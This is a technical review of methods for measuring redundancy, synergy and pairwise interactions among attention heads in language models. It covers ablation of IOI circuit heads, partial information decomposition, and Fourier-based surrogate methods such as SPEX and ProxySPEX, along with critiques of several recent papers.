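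All three heads rank among the top 26 of 144 in the noising scores of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, and head 9.9 has the highest denoising score of any head. The experiment shows that these heads contribute little when the other nine are missing. This makes sense for the name movers, since without the S-inhibition heads they have much less to steer them away from the repeated name. Aghilar and colleagues also report a perfect rank correlation between the standalone gain and patching, but they acknowledge that this is true by definition.

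The scores are more informative as ranges, since a head's effect in any of these contexts must lie between U and U + R + S. The earlier study's noising scores for heads 9.9, 9.6, 8.6 and 5.5 all fall within these ranges, even though the two studies used different prompts.

R measures redundancy only when a head's smallest gain is zero or above. Head 9.6 has by far the highest R, at 1.368, but most of that value reflects harm. A substitute that made the head unnecessary would reduce its gain from 0.153 to zero, which accounts for only 0.153 of R. The other 1.214 comes from a context in which restoring the head makes the model worse. Heads 9.9 and 10.0 already have negative standalone gains, so all of their R reflects additional harm.

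The pair scores, averaged over pairs with the same combination of roles, look like this:

| Pair | Number of pairs | Mean synergy | Mean redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction with S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate token with S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate token with induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |

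The first three rows fit the published circuit, in which the S-inhibition heads depend on similar signals from the induction and duplicate token heads. The near-zero scores are the most useful part of the table because a redundancy of 0.000 means the interaction wasn't noticeably negative in any of the 256 contexts, which an average couldn't have shown.

The last two rows contradict the paper's summary. Aghilar and colleagues predicted that heads with the same role would mainly be redundant, and they report that result in both the table's caption and the appendix. But name mover pairs have more synergy (0.272) than redundancy (0.165), and the gap is larger for S-inhibition heads. The main text does describe the S-inhibition pairs as mildly synergistic. The appendix contains another inconsistency. It lists heads 5.5 and 7.3 as the pair with the strongest synergy after subtracting redundancy,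 at 0.193, but the four induction and S-inhibition pairs average 0.380, so at least one of them must be stronger.

The name mover result is compatible with redundancy among the name movers. Each figure is an average of maxima, and the two maxima for a pair can come from different contexts. The backup name movers were also intact throughout, which may have hidden some of the redundancy, because the interaction between two components is close to zero in a context where a third can stand in for both.

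Aghilar and colleagues also studied a set of 26 heads. It replaces backups 9.7, 10.2 and 11.9 from the circuit of Wang and colleagues with 5.6, 11.3 and 11.6, although Aghilar and colleagues describe it as the full IOI circuit. Within-role pairs were now slightly more redundant than synergistic, with a redundancy of 0.236 and a synergy of 0.203 for name movers, and 0.158 and 0.148 for S-inhibition heads. The negative name movers had the largest redundancy scores, 3.07 for 10.7 and 2.70 for 11.10, again because these heads are harmful in some contexts.

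Running every coalition of 26 heads would be impractical, so these results almost certainly come from a sample. The smallest gain for head 9.6 suggests that the sample missed important contexts. It rose from −1.214 in the ten-head study to −1.061 in the larger one, but adding heads can't raise a head's smallest gain, because every context in the ten-head study is also a context in the larger one, with the 16 added heads intact. Differences between prompts could also have contributed to the rise.

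### Interactions relative to a dataset

In the forum post *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris use resample ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on a random input from a dataset and averages over many such draws. Their interaction score measures how much two components' interaction on one input differs from what is normal for the dataset.

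Let f(x, y) be the output as a function of the activations of two components, and let x₀ and y₀ be their activations on the input of interest. With resample ablation, the usual pairwise interaction is

I = f(x₀, y₀) − E_Y f(x₀, Y) − E_X f(X, y₀) + E_X E_Y f(X, Y)

The last term draws X and Y from separate inputs. Averaging I over the whole dataset gives

K = E f(X, Y) − E_X E_Y f(X, Y)

where the first term draws both activations from the same input. MacLeod and colleagues call K the generalized cumulant product. If f multiplies its two arguments, K is their covariance. The score for a single input, the generalized Wick product, works out as I − K. The initials in the title stand for the two corresponding decompositions, which write the average output (GCPD) or the output on one input (GWPD) as a sum of such terms.

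Their worked example is f(x, y) = xy, for which the score is

(x₀ − mean of X)(y₀ − mean of Y) − covariance of X and Y

Suppose each activation is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the two are independent, K is zero, and the score is +0.25 when they match and −0.25 when they differ. If they are always equal, I and K are both 0.25 on every input, so the score is always zero. The function multiplies its inputs in both cases, but when the activations always match, no input has an unusual interaction.

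MacLeod and colleagues suggest measuring interactions on a dataset that people have checked thoroughly, then using the score to look for new inputs on which components interact in an unfamiliar way. K is more relevant for locating redundant components, because a backup relation that operates on every input contributes to K but disappears from I − K.

MacLeod and colleagues interpret the discovery of the backup name movers as evidence that K is large for the name movers and their backups. The experiment by Wang and colleagues matches the definition of K only approximately, because it combined two kinds of ablation, whereas K requires resampling for both groups. The post contains no new experiments, so how well either quantity works on a real model is still unknown.

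## Redundant and synergistic information in activations

The measures described so far all require changing activations and observing the output. Researchers can estimate statistical redundancy and synergy from activations recorded during unmodified runs. One set of recordings covers every pair of heads, so if the statistical relations matched the causal ones, researchers could find backups and cooperating components with little compute.

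### Mutual information and its parts

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a source X and a target Y,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, the average uncertainty about its value, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows X. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, so a perfect record of the flip carries 1 bit about it, while an unrelated flip carries 0. (The semicolon distinguishes I(X; Y) from the pairwise interaction I(A, B).)

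In 2010, Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced partial information decomposition (PID), which splits the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts. Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one of them (which makes two parts), and synergistic information only from both together. The parts satisfy

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Unq₁ + Unq₂ + Syn

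I(X₁; Y) = Red + Unq₁

I(X₂; Y) = Red + Unq₂

The gain-based scores of Aghilar and colleagues borrow these names but come from interventions.

As Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out, these are three equations with four unknowns. Subtracting the last two from the first gives

Syn − Red = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y)

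The data therefore determine the difference between synergy and redundancy but not their separate values. Calculating those values requires a definition of one of the four parts.

In the simplest cases, requiring that no part be negative is enough to determine all the parts. Suppose both sources are copies of a fair bit Y. Each carries 1 bit about Y, and so do the two together, so the second source adds nothing to the first. The unique and synergistic parts must all be 0, which leaves 1 bit of redundancy. Now suppose the sources are independent fair bits and Y is their XOR, which is 1 if they differ. Neither source alone provides any information about Y, so the redundant and unique parts are 0. The two sources together determine Y, so there is 1 bit of synergy.

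### Two definitions of redundancy

The most common choice in studies of language models is minimum mutual information (MMI):

Red = min{ I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y) }

Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a different definition in 2014, which Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, adopt. It starts from unique information:

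Unq₁ = min I_Q(X₁; Y | X₂), over all distributions Q that keep each source's own relation to Y

I_Q(X₁; Y | X₂) is the information X₁ adds about Y once X₂ is known. The minimum is over all joint distributions Q that keep each source's joint distribution with Y the same as in the real data, while the relationship between the two sources can vary.

The definitions disagree when the target consists of two independent fair bits and each source carries one of them:

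| Case (values in bits) | I(X₁; Y) | I(X₂; Y) | I(X₁, X₂; Y) | Redundant | Unique, each | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate bits, MMI | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate bits, Bertschinger | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, Y determines both sources, so Q must equal the real distribution. Each source then provides 1 bit about Y beyond what the other provides. This is the more natural answer, because the two sources have nothing in common. MMI compares only the amounts of information, so it counts 1 bit about one thing and 1 bit about another as the same bit. It then has to add 1 bit of synergy to reach the correct total.

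According to Riedl and Rosas, MMI is the standard choice for Gaussian variables but only an upper bound on redundancy in general. Because the data determine the difference between synergy and redundancy, overestimating redundancy also overestimates synergy by the same amount. They add that some properties researchers want from a definition are incompatible, so no single definition is best for every purpose.

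### More sources and larger activations

Two sources give 4 parts, three give 18, five give 7,579 and six give about 7.8 million. The number grows this fast because a part can describe combinations of alternatives, such as information available either from A alone or from B and C together. The Möbius coefficients need only one number per subset, or 64 for six components.

Riedl and Rosas list four ways around this: compute only the parts of interest, use a simplified decomposition, analyse small subsets and average the results, or use a summary such as O-information, which gives the net balance of synergy and redundancy. Studies of attention heads have mostly analysed pairs of heads and averaged the results.

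Activation probabilities are also hard to estimate by counting, because counting requires values that recur and activations are long vectors that almost never repeat. If 500 inputs produce 500 different activations in each of two heads, either head's activation appears to identify the input, and therefore the other head's activation, perfectly. The estimated mutual information is then at its maximum, log₂ 500 or about 9 bits, even if the heads are unrelated.

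Researchers avoid this by simplifying the vectors or modelling their distribution. Halder and colleagues convert text embeddings into a limited number of discrete values. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) trains neural networks to estimate the decomposition for image and text embeddings. The estimator needs a target with few possible values, so the paper studies multiple-choice questions. The main study of attention heads reduces each head's output to a single number.

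### Attention heads as time series

Researchers first applied PID to small neural networks, including the generative networks that Tax, Mediano and Shanahan studied in 2017. Later researchers cite that study as evidence that representations shift from redundancy to synergy during training. Riedl and Rosas also cite studies in which synergy rose as networks learned more varied tasks or types of input.

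In January 2026, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, extended this approach to language models of up to several billion parameters. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Let the model generate 100-token responses to prompts of six kinds, from correcting grammar to imagining a city in the sky.
2. At every token, record the norm (length) of each head's output vector. This gives a series of 100 numbers per head and response.
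3. For every pair of heads, measure how the two current norms predict the two next ones, and divide this information into parts.
4. Average each head's synergy and redundancy over all its pairs, rank the heads on both, and subtract one rank from the other.

The third step uses integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which extends PID to information that changes over time. At each token, information can be redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second, or synergistic, which makes 16 combinations across two consecutive tokens. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measure synergy as the information that is synergistic at both tokens, and redundancy as the information that is redundant at both.

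In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers ranked as the most redundant. Experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite followed a similar pattern. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle region a "synergistic core", after a pattern that Luppi and colleagues reported in the human brain in 2022. Pythia-1B, which has public checkpoints from throughout training, lacked the pattern at first and developed it gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

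Because these ranks are relative, some heads would rank as the most synergistic even in a model where redundancy exceeded synergy for every pair. The profile therefore shows where synergy is comparatively high, but not whether it exceeds redundancy.

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied the same pairwise decomposition to responses to ten school-level maths questions. They found the most synergistic heads away from the outermost layers in five models, but the pattern of synergy across layers was less regular. It peaked early to midway in Qwen3-4B, alternated between layers in Llama-3.1-8B, and was broad and noisy in a Gemma 3 model. Using MLP outputs instead of heads in Qwen3-8B moved the synergy towards later layers.

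### Unrelated heads can look synergistic

The weakness of MMI becomes more serious in the time-lagged version. Suppose the norms of two heads are completely independent, but each carries *a* bits about its own next value because norms tend to stay high or low for several tokens. There is no cooperation to find. The calculation starts with the information shared by every combination of present and future sources:

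| Present | Next: each head separately | Next: head 1 | Next: head 2 | Next: both jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each head separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | a |
| Head 1 | 0 | a | 0 | a |
| Head 2 | 0 | 0 | a | a |
| Both jointly | a | a | a | 2a |

"Each head separately" means that MMI takes the smallest value over the two heads. The top-left entry, the persistent redundancy, is 0 because neither head predicts the other.

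To get the persistent synergy, one removes from the bottom-right entry whatever smaller sets already provide. Within each row, take the last entry, subtract the two middle ones and add back the first. The four rows give a, 0, 0 and a. Combining these results in the same way gives a − 0 − 0 + a = 2a. The measure therefore classifies 2a bits, as much as the pair's entire predictive information, as persistent synergy, even though the heads are unrelated. (Some of the other 16 parts come out negative and cancel the excess.)

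Zhang and colleagues say they use this form of MMI. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give Williams and Beer's original formula, which takes the minimum separately for each value of the target. However, Riedl and Rosas describe that study as using MMI, and Rosas is an author of both papers. If their description is right, the synergistic core may partly consist of heads whose norms are steady and unrelated to those of other heads. A simple control would pair one head's series from one response with another head's series from a different response. Any synergy that remained couldn't reflect cooperation between the heads.

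The norm also discards most of what a head does. For example, a name mover can have the same norm when it writes "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on another. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification. They also compute it before applying the matrix that writes the head's output into the residual stream, so a large norm need not mean a large contribution. The target of the decomposition is the heads' own next norms, not the model's answer, so even real synergy between two heads may be unrelated to the task.

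### Ablating and training the core

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues supported their analysis with interventions. They ablated heads cumulatively, starting with the most synergistic, and measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of the intact and ablated models. The divergence was larger than when they ablated heads in random order. They also added noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Accuracy fell most when they added noise to the most synergistic quarter, less for a random quarter, and least for the most redundant quarter.

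They then fine-tuned half the attention heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on maths problems, with five runs per condition. After 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning, training the more synergistic half gave higher accuracy than training a random half (Hedges' g ≈ 1.4) or the more redundant half (g ≈ 5.0). Hedges' g divides the difference between two means by the spread between runs, so these values show that the conditions were well separated but don't give the accuracy gain in percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions gave no significant difference.

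These results show that the ranking identifies heads that matter for maths, but synergy may not be the reason, because the ranking also separates middle layers from early and late ones. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would remove this difference. Zhang and colleagues partly controlled for it by leaving the first and last layers out of a cumulative ablation. In a Gemma 3 model, removing the most synergistic heads first still lowered maths accuracy the most, and removing the most redundant ones first lowered it the least.

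Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the small effect of disturbing redundant heads to the robustness that redundancy provides. This explanation makes sense when one head is disturbed and its copy is intact, but it is less convincing when a quarter of all heads are disturbed together, because the copies may well be in the same quarter. If the heads backed each other up, disturbing them as a group should do more harm than the sum of their individual effects. The small effect could instead mean that these heads share information that the model hardly uses on these problems.

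Neither study compared the effect of ablating two heads together with the effects of ablating each one alone. Ablating a group of heads can do great damage because each head matters on its own, so cumulative ablation can't show whether heads with high statistical synergy also have synergistic causal effects.

### Emergence and repeated reasoning steps

Riedl and Rosas (October 2026) want to use PID to settle disputes about emergence, the idea that a system does something its parts can't account for. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. They cite the synergistic core as an example and call it "causally necessary" for capabilities that require integration. But the study of the core measures information about future norms, so it doesn't directly meet their condition. They do note that the study covers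 only pairs of heads.

One of their tests for emergence works with a signal V that describes the whole system:

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(part k now; V next)

A positive Ψ means that the signal V carries more information about its own future than the parts do when their separate contributions are added up. Redundancy lowers Ψ. If V carries 1 bit about its future and three parts each carry that same bit, Ψ is 1 − 3 = −2. A negative Ψ therefore doesn't rule out synergy.

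Riedl and Rosas also report an experiment in which groups of ten language-model agents guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden total. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success at the task, but their combination did.

Halder and colleagues, also in October 2026, decompose information about a model's final answer using steps in its written reasoning as the sources, rather than its components. They score each step by taking its redundancy with all earlier steps and subtracting a multiple of the larger of its unique and synergistic information. On a dataset of reasoning with labelled repetitions, this index was over 10 percentage points more accurate at identifying redundant steps than methods based on text similarity or information gain.

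They then count the repetitive steps in each solution. On school-level maths problems, this count correlates strongly with reasoning length in three models (0.73 to 0.95), although longer solutions also have more steps to count. A step that repeats earlier information may still influence what the model writes next. Testing this would require deleting the step and letting the model continue.

### Mutual information presented as a game

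Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, derives the entropy-based Shapley scores mentioned earlier by treating heads as players that minimise a "free energy". Several simplifying assumptions reduce the energy of a set of heads to the joint entropy of their outputs. The output of a head is the position, or sequence of positions, that receives its largest attention weight. The score for a pair, which Bouchaffra calls a Harsanyi dividend, is then

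H(i) + H(j) − H(i, j) = I(i; j)

This is the mutual information between two attention patterns. It can't be negative, and it doesn't involve the model's output. Bouchaffra interprets positive dividends as synergy, but a positive value here means that two heads attend in related ways. The general formula in the main text would give the opposite sign, but an appendix adds a minus sign that reverses that.

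The reported values also look like the sampling ceiling described earlier. Bouchaffra used 500 maths questions, and nearly every pair of heads in BERT's first layer scored about 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500. Two heads would get exactly this score if each produced a different sequence for every question, even if their attention patterns were unrelated.

The same ceiling may explain the paper's main finding, that every set of three heads had a negative dividend. For three heads, the formula with the appendix's sign is

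H(i, j) + H(i, k) + H(j, k) − H(i) − H(j) − H(k) − H(i, j, k)

If one head has entropy h and every other term is at the ceiling L, the triple's score is 3L − (2L + h) − L = −h. In the first layer of GPT-2, the lowest pair score is about 5.4 and a triple containing the lowest-entropy head scores −5.403, as expected from saturation. Bouchaffra interprets the negative values as higher-order redundancy, but these estimates may reflect the number of questions more than the heads.

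Only the pruning experiment removes heads. Removing the 20% of heads with the lowest Shapley scores in GPT-2 raised perplexity on the maths questions from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing random heads raised it to about 38.0. When Bouchaffra removed 12% or less, random pruning sometimes did better. Near the ceiling, the pair terms in a head's Shapley score mostly repeat the individual entropies, so the experiment mainly tests whether heads with less varied attention are expendable. Comparing the Shapley ranking with a ranking by entropy alone would show whether the pair terms add anything.

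### The same statistics with different mechanisms

Even a perfect estimate of redundant information would not reveal whether one component can replace another. Suppose two heads can each output 0 or 1, and ablation sets a head to 0. The table compares the information they carry about the output in normal runs with their pairwise interaction, measured when the active heads output 1:

| Heads in normal runs | Output | Redundant information (bits) | Synergistic information (bits) | Pairwise interaction |
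|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both carry the same bit | Copies the first head | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both carry the same bit | 1 if either head is 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both carry the same bit | 1 only if both heads are 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| The second stays at 0 unless the first fails | 1 if either head is 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The heads carry independent bits | Sum of the two | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In normal runs of the first three networks, both heads always have the same value, and the output equals it. No statistic from those runs can distinguish the networks, but their interactions are zero, negative and positive, respectively. In the first network, the second head carries the information, but nothing downstream uses its value. In the third, the heads are statistically redundant but causally synergistic.

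The fourth row shows an idle backup. The second head never varies, so it carries no information and the pair has no redundant information under PID, even though the second head is a perfect substitute for the first. The backup name movers in GPT-2 aren't completely idle, but the more a backup's activity depends on the main head failing, the less it shows up in recordings of normal runs. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) illustrates another risk of the terminology, because it calls heads "information redundant" when they carry negligible information. In PID, such heads have no redundant information, and some of them could be idle backups.

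The last row shows that synergistic information can occur without causal interaction. The two heads are independent and their contributions add, so ablating them shows no interaction. But determining the sum requires knowing both bits. Under either definition of redundancy, the decomposition gives 1 bit of synergy and half a bit of redundancy. A network could therefore contain a lot of synergistic information even if all its effects were additive.

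### What ablation can add

Experiments on real models show the difference between carrying information and using it. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranks the heads of Geneformer by how well their attention recovers known regulatory links between genes. Replacing the attention patterns of the top five or ten heads with uniform weights left the model's score for predicting the results of disabling genes at 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes this to distributed redundancy, but another possible explanation is that the model doesn't use those attention patterns for this prediction. One could distinguish the two explanations by ablating larger groups of heads until the score fell, then checking whether the top heads made a difference once the others were gone.

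Conversely, *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user), reports an attention head that could be found only by ablation, because its attention pattern did not suggest that it mattered.

Xiu and colleagues compared PID with an intervention across 26 vision-language models. They used the image and the text as sources and the model's answer as the target, then removed the image and measured the fall in accuracy. Models with more synergy tended to lose more accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.74 on two benchmarks and 0.46 and 0.40 on two others. This is better evidence than most that the statistic reflects what a model uses. But the two measurements aren't independent, because they estimated the text's own information by running the models with the image replaced by noise. They also describe PID as correlational, and the result concerns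 inputs, not components that might replace each other.

A similar comparison is feasible for attention heads. In GPT-2 small, an experimenter could jointly ablate the heads in each of the 100 pairs with the most redundant information and in 100 control pairs from the same layers. Including one baseline run and a single ablation of each of the 144 heads, this takes 345 runs per prompt, compared with 10,441 for testing every pair. If the high-scoring pairs had more negative interactions than the controls, the statistic would be useful for choosing which pairs to ablate. It would still miss idle backup heads, because the recorded activations contain no sign of their backup role.

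## Estimating interactions with a limited number of runs

Testing every pair of heads is feasible in GPT-2 small, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the model and the size of the sets:

| Components | Pairs | Triples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads (IOI circuit) | 325 | 2,600 | 67,108,864 |
| 96 heads (three layers of Llama-3.1-8B) | 4,560 | 142,880 | 8 × 10²⁸ |
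| 144 heads (GPT-2 small) | 10,296 | 487,344 | 2 × 10⁴³ |
| 1,024 heads (Llama-3.1-8B) | 523,776 | 178,433,024 | 2 × 10³⁰⁸ |

Each combination also needs a run on every prompt. In *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), testing one set of ablated heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 120 questions took about 1.7 seconds on one H100 GPU. At that speed, ablating every pair of the model's heads would take 63 million forward passes and about ten days. Ablating every triple would take almost ten years.

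### Linear surrogates

A surrogate model replaces most of these runs with predictions. The experimenter ablates random sets of components, records v(S) for each, and fits a simple function that predicts v for untested sets. Shah, Ilyas and Madry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, called the general task component modeling. They focused on a special case, component attribution, which estimates how much each component matters for a given prediction.

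The simplest surrogate is linear:

v(S) ≈ b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the components i in S

Ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as unknowns. For a model with 1,024 heads, that is 1,025 runs, because there is one weight per head plus an intercept. LASSO needs fewer if most heads don't matter. It adds a penalty λ Σ |wᵢ| to the squared error, which sets many of the weights wᵢ to exactly zero. According to compressed sensing theory, if only k of N heads matter and their effects add up, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k log(N/k). For 5 heads out of 1,024, that is about 27 times a constant.

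When components interact, the weights depend on how many components each run removes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, worked this out for runs that patch each component independently with probability p. They estimate a component's effect as the difference between the average output with and without the patch. If all interactions are pairwise, the expected estimate is

drop from patching i alone + p × Σ (extra drop from patching i and j together)

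The sum runs over all other components j. It gives 0 + p for a member of an OR pair and 1 − p for a member of an AND pair. If each run patches 2% of the components, these scores are 0.02 and 0.98, close to the noising scores. If each run patches half of the components, the scores are the Banzhaf values, which are 0.5 for every member of the OR, AND and additive pairs. A linear surrogate therefore gives backups either almost no weight or the same weight as other components, and distinguishing them requires pairwise terms.

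### The Fourier expansion

One could add a term for every pair, triple and so on, using the Möbius coefficients. Most recent work uses a Fourier expansion instead:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), summed over every set T of components

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| v(S), summed over every coalition S

The sign is positive if S contains an even number of T's members and negative if it contains an odd number. For the three basic pairs, the coefficients are:

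| Case | F(none) | F(A) | F(B) | F(A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| AND | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 |
| Additive | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |

The cases differ only in the pair coefficient. In larger networks, this coefficient equals a quarter of the unweighted average of the pair's interaction over all contexts. Researchers can also convert the coefficients into other scores, such as the Shapley value of component i, which is −2 Σ F(T)/|T| over the sets T of odd size that contain i.

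The squared coefficients show how much each term contributes to the variance of v across random coalitions. In the OR and AND cases, the pair term accounts for a third of the variance, so the best linear surrogate has an R² of 2/3. (R² is the share of the variance that a surrogate explains.)

The expansion can be estimated from a small number of runs if only a few of its coefficients are large (sparsity) and those coefficients involve few components (low order). A hundred components have about 79 million sets of up to five members. If only 200 of these sets matter, the compressed-sensing formula gives about 2,600 runs times a constant, because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate sets. Not every mechanism is sparse in this sense. A behaviour that needs all ten of ten components has a single nonzero Möbius coefficient but 1,024 Fourier coefficients of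 equal size.

The advantage of the Fourier basis is that it resists noise. A Möbius coefficient for five components is a signed sum of 32 particular values of v. If each value has independent noise of variance σ², the coefficient has noise of variance 32σ². A Fourier coefficient is an average over all M sampled runs, so its noise has variance of only σ²/M. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) reports that an earlier algorithm based on Möbius coefficients failed in practice because it amplified noise. Noise matters even for logit differences, which don't vary between repeated runs, because the many small terms that a surrogate leaves out act like noise. Converting the results to Möbius coefficients partly brings the problem back, since the conversion multiplies any error in the Fourier coefficient of a five-component set by 32.

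### SPEX

LASSO can fit a Fourier expansion, but the program must list every candidate set, and with 79 million candidates the computation becomes a problem even if the number of runs does not. SPEX avoids the list by choosing its coalitions so that the results reveal which sets matter:

1. Connect every component to a random selection of eight switches, and keep a component intact when an odd number of its switches are on. Run the model on all 256 switch settings. Do this for three different random wirings.
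2. Apply a Fourier transform to the 256 outputs of each wiring. This gives 256 sums, each of which adds up the coefficients of many sets. Because few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.
3. Find out which set that coefficient belongs to. The program repeats the runs with a chosen group of components flipped, from intact to ablated or the reverse. The sum changes sign if the unknown set contains an odd number of the group's members.
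4. Subtract the coefficient from the sums of the other wirings that include it. This may leave another large coefficient on its own, so the program repeats the search until it finds no more.

With 1,024 heads, flipping one component at a time in step 3 would take 1,024 repeats. Kang and colleagues instead flip groups of components chosen using an error-correcting code, a method for recovering a message from a noisy signal, so about 50 repeats are enough for sets of up to five components. The total is roughly 3 × 256 × 50 = 38,400 runs, or 18 hours at 1.7 seconds each.

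Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to parts of the input, such as words and sentences. It reconstructed the model's output up to 20% more faithfully than methods that assign each part a single score.

### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy assumption

Butler and colleagues reduced the number of runs about tenfold by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a large set has a large coefficient, some of its subsets do too. To test this, they listed the sets with the k largest coefficients and checked how often removing one member from a set gave another set on the list. The average rate was above 80% on samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task.

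That figure is easier to reach than it sounds, because every single-component term passes as long as the constant term is on the list. For example, if a behaviour needs any two of three components, the constant, the three single terms and the triple have nonzero coefficients, while the pair coefficients are zero because positive and negative interactions cancel. The triple fails the test completely, yet the average is still 4/5. Butler and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which requires all of a set's subsets to be on the list. It fell somewhat as k grew but still supported the assumption. All these measurements concern words and image patches, so they don't establish that interactions among attention heads are hierarchical.

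The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on coalitions drawn uniformly at random.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. Each tree splits the runs by whether one component is intact, then splits the two groups again. Each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. At a split on component A, half the sum of the two branches gives the terms without A, and half their difference gives the terms with A. In the tests on reviews and captions, about 200 coefficients were enough.
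4. Refit the retained coefficients by regression if this improves predictions on held-out runs.

Trees suit hierarchical functions because they choose one split at a time. A tree can split on A because A matters on average, then split on B only on the side where B matters. AND and OR pairs both have nonzero single coefficients, so trees can in principle find either. But Ghorbani and Zou give an example of two neurons that help only when both are present or both are absent. This function has only a pair coefficient, so splitting on either neuron first looks useless. In simulations by Butler and colleagues, boosted trees did poorly on functions built from interactions among random sets of five inputs, with no lower-order terms.

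### Interactions among 96 heads

Butler and colleagues then applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the high-school US history section of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 separately, with 96 heads in each group. For each group, they zero-ablated 5,000 random subsets of heads and measured accuracy on 120 questions, which took about 2.5 hours.

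They fitted LASSO and ProxySPEX to these results, used each surrogate to choose the best set of heads of a given size, and tested the pruned models on the other 111 questions. As a third method, they tried 5,000 random sets of the target size and kept the best. ProxySPEX gave the highest test accuracy at all three sizes in all three groups. Its lead over LASSO suggests that pair and higher-order terms help to choose a set of heads. The size of the lead is uncertain, because an accuracy near 75% on 111 questions has a standard error of about four percentage points.

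They also divided the squared Fourier coefficients among single heads, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. Interactions took a larger share in deeper layers, and most of the increase came from interactions within a layer. Heads in the same layer can interact only downstream, so it is surprising to find more of these interactions in layers 30–32, where little of the network remains.

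Part of the within-layer share comes from the ablation procedure. After removing heads, Butler and colleagues multiplied the layer's remaining output by the total number of heads divided by the number retained. If a layer has two heads that each add 1 to the output, the result is 2 with both heads and still 2 with either one alone after rescaling. The heads look redundant even though their contributions add up exactly. In a layer of 32 heads, the distortion is smaller for any one pair, but it affects all 496 pairs. Butler and colleagues used the same rescaling for all three groups, so it doesn't obviously explain the growth with depth. Using accuracy as the metric could also create interactions, because it scores each answer only as right or wrong.

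The budget was large enough to measure every pairwise interaction directly. Ablating each of the 96 heads and each of the 4,560 pairs, with all other heads intact, takes 4,657 runs including the baseline. These runs would measure the interactions in the model's normal state, whereas the 5,000 random subsets each removed about half the heads. The surrogate adds higher-order terms and predictions for heavily pruned models, so it is better suited to pruning than to finding backups in normal use.

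### Finding important heads without interactions

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat interactions as noise. They zero-ablate random sets of heads, chosen so that each head is ablated about equally often. They then fit a linear surrogate with LASSO and select the five heads whose removal appears to reduce performance the most. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, ablating the five heads lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by an average of 40.6 percentage points from a baseline of 78.5%. The average score on four general benchmarks fell by only 1.0 point.

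They compared this method with ranking heads by single ablations and with a greedy search, which tests every head again after each removal. These are the drops in task performance, in percentage points, from ablating the five selected heads:

| Task | Greedy search, 5,120 runs | Single ablations, 1,024 runs | Compressed sensing, 100–200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
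| Python programming | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 |

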